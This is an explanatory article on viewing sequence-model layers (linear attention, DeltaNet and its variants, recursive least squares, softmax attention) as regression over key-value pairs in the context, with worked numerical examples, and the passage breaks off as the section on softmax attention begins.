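# Test-time regression: sequence models as regression over their context

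## What it means to say that a sequence model performs regression

Test-time regression describes a sequence model, such as the neural network behind GPT, as fitting a function to pairs of items it has already processed and then applying that function to the next item. A person does something similar when they fit a line to some measurements and use it to predict a new value. The name comes from *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025). "Test time" is the period when a trained network is in use, and the fitting happens during this period, starting afresh for every input.

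"A sequence model performs regression" can be a claim about one component of the network or about how the whole trained network behaves. Evidence for one claim is often no evidence for the other.

### Tokens, layers, keys, values and queries

A sequence model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first replaces each token with a vector, and at the end it turns the output vector at each position into a prediction, usually a probability for every possible next token. The context is all of the current input up to the position where the model predicts.

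Between the input and the output, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns one row of vectors into another. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates between feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which combine information across positions. An earlier token can therefore affect the output at a later position only through the attention layers.

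Mixing layers of most modern designs start in the same way, which Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out for readers from neuroscience. From the vector $x_t$ at position $t$ the layer computes three others:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t.$$

Training sets the entries of the three matrices, which stay fixed afterwards. Each new token adds a stored pair, with the key $k_t$ as the input and the value $v_t$ as the corresponding output. The query $q_t$ is the input for which the layer must produce an output.

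### Regression and learning from a prompt

Regression means estimating a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Take the points (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 5), and look for a line through the origin, $y = wx$. No such line hits all three. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest sum of squared misses:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2.$$

Here the answer is $w = 2$. The line misses each point by 1, and at $x = 4$ it predicts 8. If each input is several numbers, $x_i$ and $w$ become vectors and the formula stays the same.

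With few or noisy points, least squares tends to follow the noise. Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Setting $\lambda = 2$ lowers the slope to 1.75 and the prediction at 4 to 7. If the true coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero and the noise is also Gaussian, ridge regression achieves the lowest possible average squared error when $\lambda$ equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. Statisticians call such a method Bayes-optimal, and experimenters compare trained networks against it.

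The networks come into it through in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the prompt while the trained weights stay unchanged. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog". With real words it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the task from the prompt or recognised one it had met in training. So they replaced the words with numbers. Their prompts have the form $x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$, where $f$ is a fresh random draw from some class of functions, for example all linear ones. A model $M$ learns the class in context up to error $\varepsilon$ if, averaged over prompts $P$,

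$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The definition looks only at the model's answers. How training produced the model, and what happens inside it, play no part.

### Two claims that can come apart

Saying that a sequence model performs regression can mean that one layer's computation is a regression of its values on its keys, or that the whole trained model predicts from the examples in its prompt as a known regression method would.

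The claim that a layer performs regression concerns a formula, so algebra can settle it for a given design without any training. Testing the claim that a trained model performs regression requires running the model on many prompts and comparing its answers with those of least squares or ridge regression. Garg and colleagues did this for transformers and linear functions, and found errors comparable to those of least squares. The statement that a model "does gradient descent in context" is ambiguous in the same way. Gradient descent improves a fit by repeated small corrections, and Wang and colleagues point out that some models learn such a procedure in training, while in others the designer built the step into the layer.

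A single prompt is enough to distinguish the two claims. The three points above can be written as the tokens 1, 3, 2, 5, 3, 5, followed by the query 4. Least squares on the points gives 8. Suppose a one-layer model performs exact least squares on its keys and values, and its matrices make each token's key and value equal to the token itself. The layer stores (1, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and so on, fits the function $m(k) = k$, and outputs 4. The layer claim holds exactly, and the inner loss, which is the error of the fitted function on the layer's own pairs, is zero, but the output is useless as a prediction from the three points.

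Taking each key from the previous token does not fix this model. The layer then stores the three wanted pairs, but also the accidental ones in between, (3, 2), (5, 3) and (5, 4). The slope comes out at about 0.95 and the answer at about 3.8. The same shift does work in other tasks, such as a recall task studied by Wang and colleagues, in which the model must return whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a cue. One layer with the previous token as key is enough for that task when the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, because the accidental pairs then contribute nothing to the answer. The usefulness of a layer's regression therefore depends on which pairs the layer receives, and the claim that a layer performs regression does not specify them.

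The opposite case is a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that takes in the whole prompt as one long vector and has no keys, values or queries. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained such networks on noisy linear functions of eight variables, with new Gaussian coefficients for every prompt. With enough training compute, both the perceptrons and transformers came close to the error of Bayes-optimal ridge regression. As far as error can show, the model claim holds for these perceptrons, even though they have no layer to which the layer claim could apply.

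With more than 26 examples in the prompt, the plain perceptrons failed to learn in context and did about as well as always answering zero. The MLP-Mixer, a related design that also lacks attention, stayed near the optimum even for very long prompts, so the lack of attention does not explain the failure.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested thirteen architectures, including older recurrent networks (which carry a running summary from token to token) and convolutional networks (which process a sliding window of tokens). All thirteen could learn linear regression in context in the easier settings. The recurrent networks are a less clear counterexample than the perceptrons, though, because *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks trained on in-context regression can find the same solution as a simple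 attention layer. A design without explicit keys and values may therefore learn something equivalent during training.

The claim that a model predicts like ridge regression applies to some range of prompts, typically those resembling the training prompts, and it can fail outside that range even when the task is the same. In the hardest linear regression setting tested by Lee and colleagues, transformers and two newer architectures, Mamba and RetNet, matched ridge regression at 31 examples, the most that any training prompt contained. With more examples, the models' performance deteriorated quickly, whereas ridge regression would on average have improved.

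### The general objective

Wang and colleagues express the layer claim in a form that covers many designs at once. At position $t$ the layer has $t$ pairs. It chooses a function $m_t$ from a set $\mathcal{M}$ and applies it to the query:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i^{(t)} \lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2, \qquad y_t = m_t(q_t).$$

*Test-time regression* describes the left-hand formula as memorisation and the right-hand one as retrieval. Suppose a text contains the phrase "Hakuna Matata" and later "Hakuna" again. A function that maps the vector for "Hakuna" (the key) to the vector for "Matata" (the value) works as a memory of the phrase, because applying it to the second "Hakuna" retrieves "Matata". Finding a function that maps every stored key close to its value is a regression problem.

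A designer has three choices to make.

- The weights $\gamma_i^{(t)}$ set how much each pair counts. They can all be equal, shrink with the age of the pair, or depend on how similar the key is to the current query.
- The regressor class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of functions the layer may fit, such as all linear maps or all small neural networks of a certain shape.
- The solver is the procedure that looks for the minimum. It may be an exact formula, or it may be a single step of gradient descent.

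The "$\approx$" in the objective allows a layer that takes only one crude step towards the minimum to count as a regression layer. This is how the framework can include linear attention, the delta rule and softmax attention, but it also means that the label "regression" doesn't guarantee a good fit. The regression reading is also not always the only one. For the simplest layer, which adds up products of values and keys, Irie and Gershman give a different local objective, which rewards agreement between the stored value and the layer's output and contains no squared error. For the delta rule, their objective is the squared error on the newest pair, so the two accounts agree. The framework covers only layers that use keys, values and queries; Wang and colleagues list convolutional architectures among those outside it.

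The objective also assumes that a single function fits the whole context. With equal weights, the layer treats all pairs, old and new, as examples of the same target. Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 arrive with outputs following $y = 2x$, and then the same inputs arrive with outputs following $y = -2x$. Least squares with equal weights gives a slope of 0, which is wrong for both halves. A forgetting factor of one half, which halves the weight of every older pair at each step, brings the slope to about −1.56, much closer to the current slope of −2. If the target had stayed the same and the outputs were noisy, that forgetting would have thrown away useful data. The weights therefore encode a guess, set by the layer's designer or learned in training, about how long the past stays relevant.

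### Where the idea came from

The link between memory and regression for linear functions is more than fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors, each a key and an item, by summing their outer products in one matrix, and recalled an item by multiplying the matrix by its key. The result is the wanted item plus crosstalk, a mixture of the other items weighted by how much their keys overlap with the one used. Recall is perfect only if the keys are orthogonal. A year later, Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, replaced the sum with the least-squares matrix. This makes recall perfect whenever the keys are linearly independent, and otherwise gives the best linear approximation. They noted that linear regression of the stored items on the keys produces the same matrix.

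In these memories the keys and items came from outside. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" added a network that learns what to store. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991) and *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), a slow network, trained in the ordinary way, changes the weights of a second network at every time step, and those weights serve as short-term memory. In one of the 1991 experiments, a driver parks in one of three slots and later has to find the car. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to store the slot in the fast network's weights and keep it there despite distracting inputs. In one version of the method, each weight change is the product of two of the slow network's outputs, which would now be called a key and a value. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved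 that linear attention is formally equivalent to this scheme and replaced its additive update with the delta rule.

The claim that a sequence model's layers themselves perform regression has a separate, shorter history. The function-class experiments that Garg and colleagues began in 2022 treat the trained network largely as a black box and test which regression method its answers resemble. *Test-time regression* appeared in January 2025, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026. Other groups were reaching much the same view of layers. *MesaNet* starts by observing that the recurrent layers of DeltaNet, Mamba and xLSTM all follow from a regression objective over the context, and it develops a layer that solves its regression problem more fully. *It's All Connected* also traces existing architectures to a squared-error loss, then tries other losses.

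## Linear attention and the delta rule as ways of solving least squares

The simplest regressor class is the set of linear maps, which multiply a key by a matrix $M$. Linear attention, DeltaNet and most of their successors keep such a matrix as their memory of the context. They differ in how close $M$ comes to the least-squares matrix for the stored pairs, and in how much computation they use to compute it.

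An example with two key-value pairs shows the differences. The key (1, 0) has the value 1, and the key (0.8, 0.6) has the value 0. Both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so they point in similar directions. Because the values are single numbers, $M$ is a row of two numbers, and the layer's output for a key is the dot product of that row with the key.

### Exact least squares

Give every pair the same weight, and stack the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and the values as the rows of $V$. The inner loss and its gradient are

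$$L(M)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-Mk_i\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla L(M)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(Mk_i-v_i)k_i^\top = MK^\top K-V^\top K.$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$M=V^\top K\,(K^\top K)^{-1}.$$

The factor $V^\top K$ is the sum of the value-key outer products. The matrix $K^\top K$ describes how the keys' coordinates vary together, and is proportional to the keys' covariance matrix when they average to zero. $K^\top K$ is invertible only if the keys span the key space. With fewer pairs than key dimensions, many matrices fit perfectly, and Wang and colleagues take the smallest. A ridge penalty $\lambda$ also removes the problem by replacing $K^\top K$ with $K^\top K+\lambda I$.

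In the example,

$$K^\top K=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^\top K=(1,\;0),\qquad M=(1,\;-1.33).$$

This $M$ returns 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0.8, 0.6), so it fits both pairs. The entry −1.33 has no effect at (1, 0), and at (0.8, 0.6) it contributes −0.8, which cancels the 0.8 from the other entry. A linear memory can therefore store different values for similar keys, as long as the keys are linearly independent and the solver accounts for their overlap.

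### Linear attention

Now replace $K^\top K$ by the identity matrix, so that there is nothing to invert. The result is linear attention:

$$M=V^\top K=\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_ik_i^\top,\qquad y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t).$$

In the example, $M=(1, 0)$. The answer at (1, 0) is still right, but at (0.8, 0.6) the layer returns 0.8 instead of 0. The error is the first value multiplied by the overlap of the keys, which is the crosstalk in Kohonen's 1972 memory. Linear attention gives the least-squares answer only if the keys are orthogonal and have length 1. A space of dimension $D$ can contain at most $D$ such keys, and Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear attention layer with more than $D$ associations will make retrieval errors.

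Without the inverse, the output can also grow as pairs accumulate in the context. If the pair with key (1, 0) and value 1 occurs ten times, least squares returns 1 at that key and linear attention returns 10. Wang and colleagues connect this growth to the instability of linear attention in training, and they explain the common remedy of normalising the layer's output as a rough substitute for the inverse.

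Linear attention is exactly one step of full-batch gradient descent on the least-squares objective, starting from $M=0$. The gradient of the loss over all pairs is $-V^\top K$ there, so a step of size 1 gives $V^\top K$, the matrix linear attention uses. In the example, a second step would give (0.36, −0.48). Each step shrinks the distance to the least-squares matrix by a fifth, so it takes 21 steps to bring that distance below 1% of its starting value. If the keys were orthogonal and of length 1, a single step would give the right answers at both keys. Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by $(K^\top K)^{-1}$, corrects for the correlation between keys and reaches the solution in one step.

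Linear attention also follows from Irie and Gershman's objective, which rewards agreement instead of penalising squared error. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) uses a similar objective. The squared-error and agreement objectives both give linear attention because the gradient of the squared error at $M=0$ contains only value-key products. Describing linear attention as a sum of correlations gives the same outputs. The regression view is useful mainly because it shows which factor the layer leaves out, which lets us predict when the layer will fail.

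Two extensions follow from the same derivation. One replaces each key $k$ by a fixed nonlinear function of it, $\phi(k)$. The memory is then nonlinear in the key, but the fit is still linear least squares, and linear attention with such a feature map again ignores the correlations, now among the vectors $\phi(k_i)$. The other extension gives older pairs less weight. If every step multiplies the weight of all older pairs by a forgetting factor $\gamma_t$, and the layer again puts the identity in place of the matrix it should invert, the sum becomes a recurrence:

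$$M_t=\gamma_tM_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top.$$

RetNet, gated linear attention and the state-space model Mamba-2 all use this update, though they differ in the details of how they compute $\gamma_t$. Decay shrinks all old content by the same factor. With $\gamma_t=0.5$ at the second pair, the unwanted answer at (0.8, 0.6) falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the correct answer at (1, 0) also falls, from 1 to 0.5.

### The delta rule

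Instead of starting again from zero with all pairs, a layer can keep the previous matrix and take one gradient step on the newest pair alone:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is the delta rule, and DeltaNet is the layer built on it. The bracketed term is the old memory's error on the new pair. The layer computes the step size $\beta_t$, usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. Engineers have used the same update in signal processing since 1960, under the name least mean squares.

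In the example with $\beta_t=1$, the first pair gives $M=(1, 0)$, as before. At (0.8, 0.6) this memory returns 0.8 where the value is 0, so the error is −0.8, and the update gives

$$M=(1,0)-0.8\cdot(0.8,0.6)=(0.36,\,-0.48).$$

The layer now correctly returns 0 at (0.8, 0.6), but its answer at (1, 0) has dropped from 1 to 0.36. A correction at one key changes the answer at any other key in proportion to their dot product. Here the dot product of 0.8 caused the original error, and it also means that most of the correction applies to the older key, (1, 0).

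Unlike the least-squares solution, the delta rule's result also depends on the order of the pairs. If the key (0.8, 0.6) with value 0 comes first, it leaves the empty memory unchanged. The other pair then produces $M=(1, 0)$, the same wrong answer as linear attention.

Repeating the two pairs in their original order improves the delta rule's answer at (1, 0), which is 0.36 after the first round, 0.59 after the second, 0.74 after the third and 0.99 after the tenth. The exact solver needed each pair only once. *MesaNet* makes the same comparison more generally: an exact least-squares layer can store a new association after seeing it once, while DeltaNet usually needs several presentations. Repetition favours the delta rule over linear attention, because a pair that the memory already returns correctly produces no error and so no change. Irie and Gershman explain that the rule writes only the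 difference between the target and the value currently associated with the key.

One common use of the delta rule is hard to explain as regression. Yang and colleagues note that step sizes up to 2 give DeltaNet better state tracking, the ability to follow something that changes with each token, such as the position of a switch. With a key of length 1 and a step size of 2, the error on the newest pair changes sign but keeps its size, so the fit to that pair does not improve, but the layer gains the ability to reverse part of its memory.

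### Longhorn's step size and Gated DeltaNet's decay

The delta rule leaves open how large a step should be. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, obtain the step from an objective that weighs fitting the new pair against disturbing the memory:

$$M_t=\arg\min_M\;\frac12\lVert M-M_{t-1}\rVert_F^2+\frac{\delta_t}{2}\lVert v_t-Mk_t\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives $M_t=M_{t-1}+\delta_t(v_t-M_tk_t)k_t^\top$, with the new matrix on both sides. To remove it from the right-hand side, multiply both sides by $k_t$ and solve for the remaining error. It equals the old error divided by $1+\delta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$. Longhorn's update is therefore the delta rule with

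$$\beta_t=\frac{\delta_t}{1+\delta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2}.$$

When $\delta_t=0$, the layer ignores the new pair. As $\delta_t$ grows without limit, the step size approaches $1/\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, which fits the new pair exactly while changing the matrix as little as possible.

Longhorn's step can't overshoot, however long the key is. With a fixed step of $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length 2, the delta rule does overshoot, turning an error of 1 into an error of −3. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes fixed learning rates as mismatched to the scale of the keys for this reason, and divides the step by the squared key length plus a small constant. Gated DeltaNet instead rescales every key to length 1.

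Liu and colleagues trained an approximation of the layer they derived. The exact update multiplies the old memory by $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$, but products of such matrices do not suit the parallel algorithm they used, so they kept only the diagonal of $k_tk_t^\top$. In the example, with $\delta_t=1$ at the second pair, the exact update lowers the answer at (0.8, 0.6) from 0.8 to 0.4. The diagonal version lowers it only to about 0.54, because it shrinks the first entry of $M$ without making the second one negative.

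Gated DeltaNet adds decay, and Wang and colleagues show that the decay amounts to an L2 penalty, the penalty of ridge regression. Add $\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ to the loss on the newest pair and take one gradient step:

$$M_t=(1-\beta_t\lambda_t)M_{t-1}+\beta_t(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top.$$

Yang and colleagues write their update as

$$M_t=\alpha_tM_{t-1}(I-\eta_tk_tk_t^\top)+\eta_tv_tk_t^\top.$$

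Setting $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t\lambda_t$ and $\eta_t=\beta_t/\alpha_t$ turns one formula into the other, provided the values are also multiplied by $\alpha_t$. Ordinary ridge regression applies its penalty once to the whole fit, whereas Gated DeltaNet applies it at every token, so it shrinks an old pair's contribution many times and a recent pair's only a few times.

The table compares the updates. Each update starts from the memory (1, 0), which stores the first pair exactly, and processes the second pair. The last column gives the sum of the squared errors on both pairs.

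| Update at the second pair | $M$ | Answer at (1, 0), target 1 | Answer at (0.8, 0.6), target 0 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Linear attention, decay 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Delta rule, step 1 | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Longhorn, $\delta=1$ | (0.68, −0.24) | 0.68 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
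| Gated DeltaNet, decay 0.5, step 1 | (0.18, −0.24) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |

Among the updates that need little compute, Longhorn's partial correction has the lowest total here. Gated DeltaNet has the highest, but the total weights both pairs equally, while decay is designed to give the older pair less weight.

Whether decay helps retrieval depends on what else is in the context. Yang and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data and hid one fact in a long text for each to retrieve. When about 4,000 tokens of repetitive filler surrounded the fact, DeltaNet found it in 99.0% of cases, Gated DeltaNet in 91.4% and Mamba-2 in 65.4%. With real essays as filler, DeltaNet fell to 18.6% and Mamba-2 to 56.2%, while Gated DeltaNet reached 92.2%. Their explanation is that repetitive filler gives the layer little to store, so decay only erodes the fact, whereas essays fill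 the memory with many pairs that interfere with each other unless the layer clears them.

### Recursive least squares

A layer can also process one pair at a time and still have the exact solution at every position. The method, recursive least squares, dates from 1950. Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, write it out for a sequence memory that keeps a second matrix $P_t$, the inverse of $K^\top K+\epsilon I$ for the keys so far. With the error $e_t=v_t-M_{t-1}k_t$ and the write direction $u_t=P_{t-1}k_t$, each new pair requires

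$$g_t=\frac{1}{1+k_t^\top u_t},\qquad M_t=M_{t-1}+g_t\,e_tu_t^\top,$$

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-g_t\,u_tu_t^\top.$$

The starting values are $M_0=0$ and $P_0=I/\epsilon$. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives each new inverse directly from the old one, so no step inverts a matrix.

Recursive least squares uses the same error $e_t$ as the delta rule and differs only in the direction of the correction. It writes along $u_t$ instead of the new key, which emphasises directions that earlier keys have not covered. In the example, with a vanishingly small $\epsilon$, the vector $g_tu_t$ is (0, 1.67), at right angles to the older key (1, 0). Writing the error of −0.8 along this vector gives the least-squares solution, $M=(1,-1.33)$, and leaves the answer at (1, 0) unchanged.

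Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, use this to connect the two families of layers. One can either keep the plain sum of linear attention and multiply each query by $P_t$ before reading, or keep the delta rule and replace the key in the writing step with $g_tu_t$. They prove that both give the least-squares answer with a ridge penalty at every position. Linear attention and DeltaNet are thus different approximations to the same layer. They differ because linear attention omits the correction for correlated keys when reading, while DeltaNet omits it when writing.

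They also prove that if keys and queries point in independent, uniformly random directions, then after enough tokens the expected squared distance from the exact layer's output is no larger for DeltaNet than for linear attention. Keys in a trained network are not random in this way, so the theorem is a reason to start from the delta rule but doesn't guarantee that DeltaNet will be closer in any particular model.

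### What each solver costs

For keys and values of dimension $D$, linear attention, the delta rule and recursive least squares all need on the order of $D^2$ operations per token, though recursive least squares has a larger constant and must store a second matrix. Solving the system from scratch at each position takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. At $D=128$, $D^2$ is 16,384 and $D^3$ is about 2.1 million.

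By this count, the computation for recursive least squares looks manageable, and the obstacle is training. During training the whole text is available at once, and graphics processors are fast when they can process many positions together as large matrix multiplications. Linear attention allows this because its memory is a sum. The usual method splits the text into chunks, processes all positions within a chunk together, and passes one matrix to the next chunk.

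The delta rule is harder to treat this way because every token multiplies the old memory by another matrix $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$. Products of such matrices do have a compact form, which *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) used to train DeltaNet in parallel. According to Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet had received limited attention before that because it was too slow to train. They also measured essentially the same training speed for Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay, as for DeltaNet.

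Recursive least squares has no known shortcut of this kind. Each $P_t$ depends on $P_{t-1}$ in a way that Tumma and colleagues could not condense into one simple step per chunk, so the computation has to go token by token. *MesaNet* adds that forgetting makes the recursion numerically unstable. *Depth Memory* (2026) uses the recursion directly, but across a network's layers instead of along the text. A network computes its layers one after another anyway, so this loses little parallelism.

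*MesaNet* avoids the recursion by keeping two decayed sums, one of value-key products and one of key-key products. For each query it then solves the linear system approximately with conjugate gradients, an iterative method. The main computation in each iteration has the same form as linear attention and can run in parallel. With zero iterations the layer reduces to gated linear attention, and with $k$ iterations it needs roughly $k$ times as many operations. The speed tests used 15 or 30 iterations. *MesaNet* presents the solver as stable however strong the forgetting, but Tumma and colleagues describe conjugate gradients as prone to numerical instability in training.

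### The recall experiment and short convolutions

Wang and colleagues tested whether the missing correction matters in a trained layer. They used multi-query associative recall, the recall task from the first section, with a fixed set of cues that each have one response. The model is given the cue-response pairs in random order, with repetitions, and then one of the cues again.

The model in the experiment is unusually small. It has a single regression layer with no feedforward block, and vectors of dimension 64. The only other component is a short convolution, which lets each key draw on the last few tokens:

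$$k_t=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}w_iW_Kx_{t-i}.$$

Setting $n=2$, $w_0=0$ and $w_1=1$ gives the shift that takes each key from the previous token, so the layer stores each response under its cue.

With 64 cue-response pairs, linear attention solved the task perfectly at every sequence length tested. With 128 pairs it no longer did, while a layer with recursive least squares still solved the task regardless of length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on the number of different pairs, not the length of the sequence. A longer sequence mostly repeats pairs that the memory already holds, which uses up no new directions in key space.

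Wang and colleagues attribute the failure at 128 to the fact that 128 keys cannot all be orthogonal in 64 dimensions, but this explanation is incomplete. If cues and responses are different tokens, the easier task already involves 128 of them, and responses also serve as keys for whatever follows. Wang and colleagues also note that trained models can succeed without perfectly orthogonal vectors. The exact solver is not guaranteed to fit 128 arbitrary pairs with a linear map on 64 dimensions either. It probably succeeds because the model only has to rank the right response above the others, and training can arrange the vectors to make that easier. The dimension is better read as a rough guide to how many keys it takes for crosstalk to become harmful than as a hard limit.

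The result also depends on the associations staying fixed and the pairs recurring. Morrill and Zemel tested their recursive-least-squares memory on reproducing whole sequences. The keys can encode position, so even a repeated item can add a new pair. Recall was perfect for sequences no longer than the memory's dimension and deteriorated gradually for longer ones, such as 512 items in 256 dimensions. Longer sequences contain more pairs in this task, so length does determine the difficulty.

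Short convolutions also matter outside such toy tasks. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which removing them from recurrent language models severely reduced performance. The regression view partly explains why, since a single layer cannot store which word followed which without some access to neighbouring tokens. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* builds the shift into the update by pairing each value with the key of the previous token.

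### Changes to the update in 2026

Tumma and colleagues looked for a replacement for $P_t$ that takes less computation. Their layer keeps a running sum of squares for each key coordinate and ignores the products between different coordinates. When it writes, it scales down the key coordinates that have been large so far and scales up those that have been small. This sum works with the chunked training scheme, and the layer trains only about 10% slower than Gated DeltaNet.

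The accuracy of the approximation depends on how the keys are oriented relative to the coordinate axes. In the example, it is exact before any further adjustment because the older key (1, 0) lies on an axis. If both keys are rotated by 45 degrees, the older key has equal coordinates, so the correction rescales both coordinates by the same amount and the layer reduces to the plain delta rule with a different step size. Tumma and colleagues therefore inspected a trained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters and found that the main directions of its keys were fairly well aligned with the axes.

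For stability, the preconditioned layers also limit the correction to between $1/x$ and $x$ per coordinate, with $x$ no larger than 2. Suppose $x=1.5$ and the corrections to both coordinates in the example are at these limits. The write key is then (0.53, 0.9) instead of (0.8, 0.6), and a step of 1 leaves an answer of 0.57 at (1, 0) and 0.03 at (0.8, 0.6). This is still far from the exact fit, but it preserves more of the older pair than the delta rule, which leaves 0.36 at (1, 0). The preconditioned layers matched or outperformed the originals on the recall task and modestly improved language modelling.

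Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, change a different part of the update. In the delta rule, the single number $\beta_t$ decides both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new value to write. Their layer uses two vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, an erase gate $b_t$ for the coordinates of the key and a write gate $w_t$ for the coordinates of the value:

$$M_t=\bar M_t+\big(w_t\odot v_t-\bar M_t(b_t\odot k_t)\big)k_t^\top.$$

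The symbol $\odot$ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of two vectors, and $\bar M_t$ is the old memory after each key coordinate has decayed at its own rate. If all entries of both gates equal $\beta_t$, the layer reduces to Kimi Delta Attention, an earlier variant with the same kind of decay. If the decay is also the same for all coordinates, the layer reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

The bracket is now generally the memory's error on a modified pair, with key $b_t\odot k_t$ and value $w_t\odot v_t$, rather than on $(k_t,v_t)$. Song (2026), in *SWGDN*, therefore interprets the update as a preconditioned gradient step on the modified pair. The update still writes in the direction of the original key, which limits how well the gates can correct for correlation between keys. In the example, without decay, the update subtracts some multiple of (0.8, 0.6) from (1, 0), and no multiple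 gives the right answer at both keys. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless report their clearest gains on retrieval from long contexts, including a test with several competing keys. Finer control over what to erase can evidently help even when it doesn't bring the layer closer to least squares.

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) uses differences between values, as well as between keys, to keep new writes from disturbing stored associations. The delta rule corrects the whole vector that the memory returns at $k_t$, while the Kronecker version corrects only one number, the strength $v_t^\top Mk_t$ of the association between this key and this value, by adding a multiple of $v_tk_t^\top$. The strength of another stored pair then changes in proportion to the overlap of the keys times the overlap of the values, so it does not change if either overlap is zero. The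 same algebra implies the drawback that the update does not erase a key's old value when the new value is orthogonal to it.

Not every recent design adds error correction. According to the comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Mamba-3 makes additive writes more expressive by combining the current key-value pair with the previous one and rotating the keys, but it does not subtract what the memory already returns.

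Song keeps the update the same but changes the key-value pairs that go into it. Where a short convolution mixes four neighbouring tokens with fixed weights, Song's layer mixes them with a small attention step, so an informative token can receive a high weight wherever it is in the window. In models of about 340 million parameters, using this layer only for the keys and values of Gated DeltaNet-2 raised the average score on a set of retrieval tests from 35.0% to 44.9%.

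In Song's measurements, consecutive pairs resemble each other more with the new mixing, so several updates in a row act somewhat like repeated gradient steps on one pair. This may explain the improvement, since the delta rule benefits from repeated presentations when keys are correlated, but the improvement could also come from selecting better content. In this comparison, the choice of pairs made a large difference with no change to the solver.

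### Layers outside the framework

Mamba and Mamba-2 fall within the framework because their recurrences are equivalent to linear attention with forgetting, although their designers started from continuous-time systems. Wang and colleagues leave out convolutional architectures, state-space models that use more general patterns of weights between positions, and a few unusual designs.

Even for a layer that qualifies, the regression objective yields only the memory update and the readout. A Gated DeltaNet block also contains short convolutions, nonlinear functions applied to the keys, queries and values, and a gate on the output. The objective explains what $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ do, but it does not determine their values. Small projections, learned in training, compute them from each token.

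## Softmax attention as local averaging

Linear attention, the delta rule and similar methods fit one linear map to the whole context and apply it to every query. Softmax attention, the standard transformer layer, fits only a constant. It compensates by fitting a new constant for each query, with most of the weight on key-value pairs whose keys are near that query.

### The best constant near the query

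Take a query $q$ and a weight $s(k,q)$ that shrinks as the key moves away from the query. The best constant is the vector $c$ with the smallest weighted squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the values:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}s(k_i,q)\,\lVert v_i-c\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,v_i}{\sum_j s(k_j,q)}.$$

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, after two 1964 papers. The weight function $s$ is the kernel, and the distance over which it falls off is the bandwidth.

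For example, let the keys be 0, 1 and 2, let each value equal its key, and let the weights be $\exp(-(k-q)^2)$. At the query 2 the three weights are 0.018, 0.368 and 1, and the average is 1.71. At the query 1 the outer keys have equal weights, so their errors cancel and the average is exactly 1.

Softmax attention is also a weighted average:

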